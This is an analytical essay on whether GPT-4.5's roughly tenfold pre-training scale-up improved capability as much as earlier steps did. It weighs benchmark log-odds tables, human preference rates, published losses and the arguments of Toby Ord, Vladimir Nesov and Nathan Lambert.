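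The second claim has much stronger support. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests OpenAI uses to assess dangerous capabilities. On practical tasks in a computer terminal, such as setting up a server to run another AI model, GPT-4.5 scored 40% and deep research 78%. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, almost double GPT-4.5's score, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

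GPT-4.5 scored higher than the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on SimpleQA and SWE-Lancer. It tied with those two and deep research on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which each of the four earned a medal 11% of the time. Epoch AI found almost no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, including one in which models work out where a photograph was taken.

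GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 at coding and mathematics without reasoning training, so the cheaper ways to improve these skills must include better post-training of non-reasoning models. Developers can also combine larger-scale pre-training with reasoning training. OpenAI raised this possibility when it launched GPT-4.5 but didn't release a reasoning version of the model. Epoch AI thinks that training one would have taken too much time, or too much of the compute OpenAI needed for experiments, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

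## Whether the step was smaller than earlier ones

No trend line shows how much GPT-4.5 should have improved on SWE-bench and AIME, but the step to GPT-4.5 can be compared with an earlier one of the same nominal size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also half a generation apart, which by OpenAI's naming convention means about ten times the training compute. OpenAI published scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on three of the same tests, and on all three GPT-4.5 gained much less over GPT-4o than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3.5. On tests where the older model scored below 80%, the two steps were much closer in size. The comparison also depends on whether GPT-4o is a fair starting point, which is the main question in the argument about GPT-4.5.

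### Two half steps on one scale

Log-odds allow a fairer comparison than percentage points when some scores are close to 100%. Here is the full conversion for MMLU:

- GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, so its odds were 0.700 / 0.300 = 2.33, and ln 2.33 = 0.85
- GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so its odds were 0.864 / 0.136 = 6.35, and ln 6.35 = 1.85, a rise of 1.00
- GPT-4o scored 87.2%, so its odds were 0.872 / 0.128 = 6.81, and ln 6.81 = 1.92
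- GPT-4.5 scored 90.8%, so its odds were 0.908 / 0.092 = 9.87, and ln 9.87 = 2.29, a rise of 0.37

A rise of 1.00 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7, and a rise of 0.37 multiplies them by about 1.4.

The scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Most of the others come from OpenAI's *simple-evals* or its launch post. The GPT-4o scores from *simple-evals* are for the May 2024 version. The Aider scores are Paul Gauthier's, as reported in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. All scores are percentages except those for DROP, which are on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit.

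| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Rise in log-odds | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0 | 86.4 | 1.00 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 0.37 |
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | 48.1 | 67.0 | 0.78 | 91.0 | 88.6 | −0.26 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 80.9 | 0.86 | 83.7 | 83.4 | −0.02 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 | 87.5 | 0.46 | – | – | – |
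| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5 | 95.3 | 1.24 | – | – | – |
| ARC (school science) | 85.2 | 96.3 | 1.51 | – | – | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 92.0 | 2.16 | – | – | – |
| MGSM (the same, in several languages) | – | – | – | 89.9 | 86.9 | −0.29 |
| Multilingual MMLU | – | – | – | 81.5 | 85.1 | 0.26 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | – | – | – | 69.1 | 74.4 | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | – | 30.7 | 38.0 | 0.32 |
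| SWE-Lancer Diamond | – | – | – | 23.3 | 32.6 | 0.47 |
| MATH | – | – | – | 76.6 | 87.1 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | – | – | – | 49.9 | 69.5 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | – | 39.0 | 62.5 | 0.96 |
| Aider polyglot (coding) | – | – | – | 23.1 | 45 | 1.00 |
| AIME 2024 | – | – | – | 9.3 | 36.7 | 1.73 |

Only the first three rows allow a like-for-like comparison. On these tests, GPT-4 gained 0.78 to 1.00, while GPT-4.5 gained 0.37 on one and nothing on the other two.

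Faulty questions can account for some of the gap on MMLU. If errors in the answer key cap scores at 95%, the two rises are 1.28 and 0.66, so GPT-4.5's step is about half the size of GPT-4's rather than about a third. OpenAI says it considers DROP and MGSM saturated for its newer models. Higher scores were still possible on HumanEval, where GPT-4.1 scored 94.5% and the small reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.3% at its highest setting. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so GPT-4.5's fall of 2.4 points amounts to about four problems and could be chance, though the lack of any gain is harder to explain.

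The median rise over all the tests in the table was 1.00 for GPT-4 and 0.37 for GPT-4.5, but the gap depends heavily on which tests are included. On tests where the older model scored below 80%, the medians are 0.93 and 0.78. GSM8K should arguably be excluded too, because OpenAI put part of its training set into GPT-4's pre-training data and let GPT-4, but apparently not GPT-3.5, write out its reasoning. Without it, GPT-4's median falls to 0.86, only slightly above GPT-4.5's. However, the 80% cut-off favors GPT-4.5 because it removes HellaSwag and ARC, where GPT-4 made large gains from a high starting point. GPT-4.5 mostly failed to make large gains on tests where the older model already scored high.

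Companies and outside testers also tend to report tests on which current models can still improve. When Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it chose well-known benchmarks that the earlier model struggled with. A test from a different period can show little improvement between two models. On GPQA Diamond, which came out after GPT-4, a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored 27% and the original GPT-4 scored 31%, although the step between those models is widely remembered as large.

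The comparison also depends on GPT-3.5's training compute, which is unpublished. If GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, rather than ten times, that is equivalent to 1.8 tenfold increases. GPT-4's median rise on the tests with room to improve would then be about 0.5 per tenfold increase, compared with about 0.7 for GPT-4.5. Over all the tests, GPT-4's rise would still be larger, at about 0.55 compared with about 0.34.

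Task length allows a comparison without a ceiling on scores. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's 50% time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Splitting each step into two equal factors gives half steps of 6 and 5 times, respectively. GPT-4.5's horizon was roughly 7.5 times the original GPT-4's, so by this measure its half step was at least as large as those. All of these ratios reflect better methods as well as more compute.

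### What people noticed

Human raters favored GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o by a smaller margin than they favored GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. For GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o, OpenAI reported preference rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% on three classes of query. In log-odds, GPT-4.5's lead was 0.27 to 0.54, roughly one to two thirds of GPT-4's lead of 0.86.

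The two studies may not have used equally demanding prompts. For GPT-4, OpenAI filtered out short and very common messages such as "Hello, ChatGPT!", which any two models would handle about equally well. Its launch post for GPT-4.5 doesn't describe a filter. People's preferences also depend on style, and OpenAI had been adjusting GPT-4o's style for months.

Karpathy, the early tester, thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 felt like the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He remembered a hackathon where people looked for prompts that showed GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, he recalled that such prompts existed but "slam dunk" examples were difficult to find. Two years later he felt he was back at the same hackathon, with everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to. He then ran five public polls comparing answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o,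 and voters preferred GPT-4o in four of them.

Toby Ord says that people "were losing their minds" over GPT-4, both inside OpenAI and on launch day, and that testers needed entirely new benchmarks to measure what it could do. He saw nothing like that with GPT-4.5.

Another commenter, who had compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in 2023, took a position in between. He said a casual user could miss GPT-4's advantages because they appeared in trick puzzles and in obscure or advanced subjects. But people who looked for them found many questions that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 answered correctly, and they shared them widely. GPT-4.5's admirers mostly talked about its taste, which he took as an accidental admission that they had no clear examples. He allowed that added compute might now bring less visible improvement, so that a tenfold increase looks the way a twofold increase used to.

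People could remember the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 so differently because the size of the improvement depended on what they used the models for. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of human test-takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored around the 90th. GPT-4 also solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles, compared with GPT-3.5's 12. But it did no better than GPT-3.5 on two Advanced Placement English exams or the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, and it did slightly worse on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition.

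The percentiles also make the leap look bigger than the scores do. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 on the bar exam and GPT-4 scored 298, an increase of 40%. That increase moved the model past most human candidates because so many of them score between those two numbers. GPT-4.5's launch post had no exam of this kind. OpenAI also had no demonstration like the one tmychow recalls from GPT-4's launch, in which the model turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. The launch video for GPT-4.5 drew attention to how small the gains over GPT-4o were.

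Nathan Lambert, who accepted the tenfold estimate, wrote in Interconnects that he almost owed his readers a "mea culpa" because he had expected the effects of this round of scaling to be obvious. He said GPT-4 had taken the experience of using these models from okay to good, and GPT-4.5 took it from great to really great. He thought GPT-4.5 was ahead of its time rather than a sign that scaling was dead, and that its value would come from combining it with reasoning training.

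None of these people measured anything, but their impressions mostly agree with the preference rates. GPT-4.5's improvement was harder to see than GPT-4's, possibly because compute had become less useful or because the model people were comparing it with was already very good.

### Ord's three claims about scaling

Ord thinks that people run three separate things together when they argue about whether scaling has slowed:

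- scaling laws, which relate training compute to test loss
- the yearly growth in the compute that companies use to pre-train their leading models
- the practical value of each tenfold increase in pre-training compute

He wouldn't be surprised if the scaling laws had continued to hold. He thinks that yearly growth in compute has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that the practical value of a tenfold increase has fallen too. He estimates that these two changes have roughly halved what larger pre-training runs add to AI progress, compared with the years before GPT-4. He doesn't claim that pre-training is finished, and he says the slump may be temporary.

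He explains the fall in practical value by suggesting that developers used the best text first. A model at GPT-4's level has already trained on most of the books ever written, so the remaining text is material such as more Reddit comments. He imagines a model that trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its test loss would keep falling as it got better at predicting nursery rhymes, but it wouldn't become more useful to users.

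There is some experimental evidence on how much the quality of text matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

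This doesn't fit a simple version of Ord's explanation, because public datasets kept improving long after people first scraped the internet. Evidently, people can get a lot of value from existing text by filtering it better and scraping more widely. But the largest of these runs used 1e19 FLOP, and the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 26 million times that. A small model can train on only the best part of a dataset, but GPT-4.5 probably needed tens of trillions of tokens, and a developer that needs so much text can't be nearly as selective. If quality matters as much as the experiment suggests, running short of good text would hurt a very large model badly, as Ord supposes.

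Ord's main evidence that practical value has fallen is that OpenAI was reportedly disappointed with GPT-4.5, hardly promoted it and soon shelved it. He adds that xAI trained an even larger model that ranked only about fifth on the market.

A critic replied that OpenAI would have moved on from GPT-4.5 even if it had been exactly on trend. Reinforcement learning was new, cheap and producing large gains, so the company had strong reason to put its money there next. The critic also cited a supposed tenfold gain on SWE-bench, which rests on an unfair comparison, but the point about incentives doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's decision shows that GPT-4.5 was a poor product for its price in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence that a tenfold increase in compute improved capability less than the previous one had.

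Ord could accept most of that, since his claim is about practical returns, which are low for a model that costs too much to run. He and his critics are partly measuring different things. Test scores are the right evidence for how much capability a tenfold increase in compute adds, and they are mixed. OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence of what a company gains by building the larger model, and it supports Ord.

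### Nesov's reply

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI companies' computing power, thinks people misjudged GPT-4.5 because they didn't see the whole improvement over GPT-4 at once. He considers GPT-4.5 very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In his view, it looked weak only compared with models released since then, some of which may already have used several times GPT-4's training compute.

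He estimates that the largest training systems grew from about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 to about 100,000 H100s in 2024, which made them about 14 times as fast. In between, companies plausibly had systems of about 30,000 H100s, roughly four times as fast as the 2022 ones. A model trained on such a system in 2023 or early 2024 would have covered more than half of the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, measured on a logarithmic scale. For users who switched from that model, GPT-4.5 would have been only about a threefold increase in compute.

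A threefold increase in compute should produce a little under half the improvement of a tenfold one. If GPT-4's step was tenfold, its median rises of 0.93 and 1.00 imply a rise of about 0.44 to 0.48 for a threefold step. GPT-4.5's median rises were 0.78 on the tests with room to improve and 0.37 on all tests, so on Nesov's figures it improved about as much for its added compute as GPT-4 had. The middle estimates put the increase over GPT-4o at 12-fold, which implies a rise of 1.0 to 1.1. GPT-4.5 fell short of that by about a quarter on the tests with room to improve and by about two thirds on all tests.

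The disagreement therefore depends heavily on GPT-4o's training compute. Four times the compute of the original GPT-4 would be about 8.4e25 FLOP, which is well above the top of Epoch AI's 80% range, but not by enough to prove Nesov wrong. He also notes that some of the newer models were lightweight and, like Meta's smaller Llama models, may not have got the full benefit of their compute.

Nesov also projects that the largest training systems of 2028 to 2030 will be 120 to 250 times as fast as the one used to train GPT-4.5. He thinks nobody can judge the effect of such an increase from people's reactions to a threefold one. This is a good reason not to treat GPT-4.5 as proof either that pre-training had failed or that later increases will improve models.

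### The problem of the baseline

Ord doesn't accept the comparison with the original GPT-4. He argues that GPT-4 improved after March 2023 largely because of better post-training. If OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same post-training, the tenfold increase in compute added very little beyond that. If it didn't, he asks why a company would neglect its most expensive model ever, unless it thought the model wasn't very good. He also asks why OpenAI didn't turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model. If the reason was that it would have been too slow or too costly, he counts that as a serious flaw in making models larger.

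HumanEval scores show why the original GPT-4 is a misleading baseline. The original GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-4.5 scored 88.6%, a rise in log-odds of 1.34, which is much larger than GPT-4's rise over GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 Turbo had reached 83.7% by November 2023, and GPT-4o scored 91.0% in May 2024, so OpenAI had made the entire gain before it released GPT-4.5.

Estimates of how much two years of better methods should add vary widely. If the two factors in Patel and Han's experiment multiply, pre-training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 3.5 times over two. That is far below the sixteenfold gain tmychow assumed, but it comes from very small models and leaves out unpublished methods and post-training. Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index with no improvement in test loss. At that rate, two years would add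 about 14 points, more than GPT-4.5's 11.4-point lead over the March 2023 GPT-4. The rate must have been lower for models without reasoning training, since GPT-4o came 14 months after that version of GPT-4 and scored only 2.6 points higher.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o avoids most of this problem but has its own. OpenAI used similar post-training methods for both models, along with some new ones for GPT-4.5. This favours the first half of Ord's dilemma, in which GPT-4.5 did get the post-training and its gain over GPT-4o shows what the extra compute added. "Very little" fairly describes that gain on HumanEval, DROP and MGSM, but not on SimpleQA, GPQA or Aider's coding test.

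Similar methods don't guarantee an equally good result, however. OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4o before GPT-4.5, and had learned from hundreds of millions of users. On MATH, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 76.6% and the November version 68.5%, so GPT-4.5's gain in log-odds was 0.72 over the May version and 1.13 over the November version. If updates to the same product can shift a score by 8 points, a first attempt at post-training a much larger model could easily have left some of its ability unused.

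Lambert suggests a practical reason why it might have. Developers improve post-training by trying many variants, which they can do much faster with a small model. He also thinks OpenAI probably trained the latest version of GPT-4o, the one in Karpathy's polls, on GPT-4.5's outputs. If Lambert is right, that version already had some of GPT-4.5's strengths, and the polls would understate what the extra compute achieved. The May 2024 version in the table can't have had this advantage, because OpenAI had probably only just begun training GPT-4.5.

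Nesov attributes the lack of a reasoning version to hardware. He estimates that a model with GPT-4.5's training compute would ideally have about 7 trillion parameters, which would need about 7 terabytes of memory at 8 bits each. The best widely available Nvidia servers of the time had 1.5 terabytes, which made long reasoning practical only for models of up to about 3 trillion parameters. Racks with 13.7 terabytes were just starting to arrive in large numbers in mid-2025. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation, that OpenAI lacked the time and spare compute to scale up reasoning training on such a large model.

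Ord treats this argument as support for his view. He says that if companies can't afford to run very large models, that helps explain why pre-training stalled and doesn't show that it was still going well. Whether the obstacle counts against scaling depends on how long it lasts. A memory shortage lasts a year or two, while a shortage of good text could be permanent.

### What a comparison of base models could settle

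Comparing the base versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, meaning the models after pre-training but before post-training, would exclude the effects of post-training. OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 on MMLU, HumanEval and the other traditional benchmarks already come from the base model, which it prompted with a few worked examples on most of the tests. Running the same tests in the same way on GPT-4.5's base model would show directly how much better its pre-training had made it than GPT-4. OpenAI could also put all three base models through identical post-training and compare the results, which would answer Ord's question about whether GPT-4.5 was at a disadvantage in post-training.

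Such a test couldn't separate the effect of extra compute from that of better data and algorithms, since OpenAI changed all of them between models. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train a smaller model with GPT-4.5's methods and GPT-4's compute. The test also wouldn't show how much reasoning training would have improved GPT-4.5, and a larger model might benefit more from that training.

The losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 are the closest thing to a public comparison of the base models. Like the test scores, they make GPT-4.5's step look smaller, less than half the size of GPT-4's. But equal falls in loss needn't be equally valuable. According to 杨 (2026, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*), Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how much of the loss is irreducible, and thinks that small reductions close to the irreducible level could bring very large gains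 in intelligence.

The same figures allow a rough check on Nesov's claim about GPT-4o. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is only 18% of the way from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-4.5's 0.876. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, and GPT-4.5 represents a 12.5-fold increase in compute over GPT-4, GPT-4o's loss corresponds to about 1.6 times GPT-4's compute. Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would then lie between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which would count against Nesov's claim.

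The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reverse this result. If GPT-4.5 shares the newer tokenizer and its tokens carry 3% more information each, the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would be about 0.878 and 0.850 in the old tokenizer's units. GPT-4o would then be 54% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which corresponds to about four times GPT-4's compute, Nesov's figure. OpenAI could settle which of the two accounts is right by publishing the loss per character of text.

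People who reassessed GPT-4.5 in 2026 rated its pre-training more favorably than its first users had. Raschka thinks the published losses, including GPT-4.5's, support his argument from the year before that pre-training was still improving but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. It also notes that the much later GPT-5.5 has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's.

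This makes GPT-5.5 a rough stand-in for the model Ord asked about, one with a base about as strong as GPT-4.5's and far more advanced post-training. GPT-5.2 had a base close to GPT-4's, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 would give some idea of how much GPT-4.5's improvement in loss helps users of reasoning models. However, OpenAI's post-training probably also improved between those two releases.
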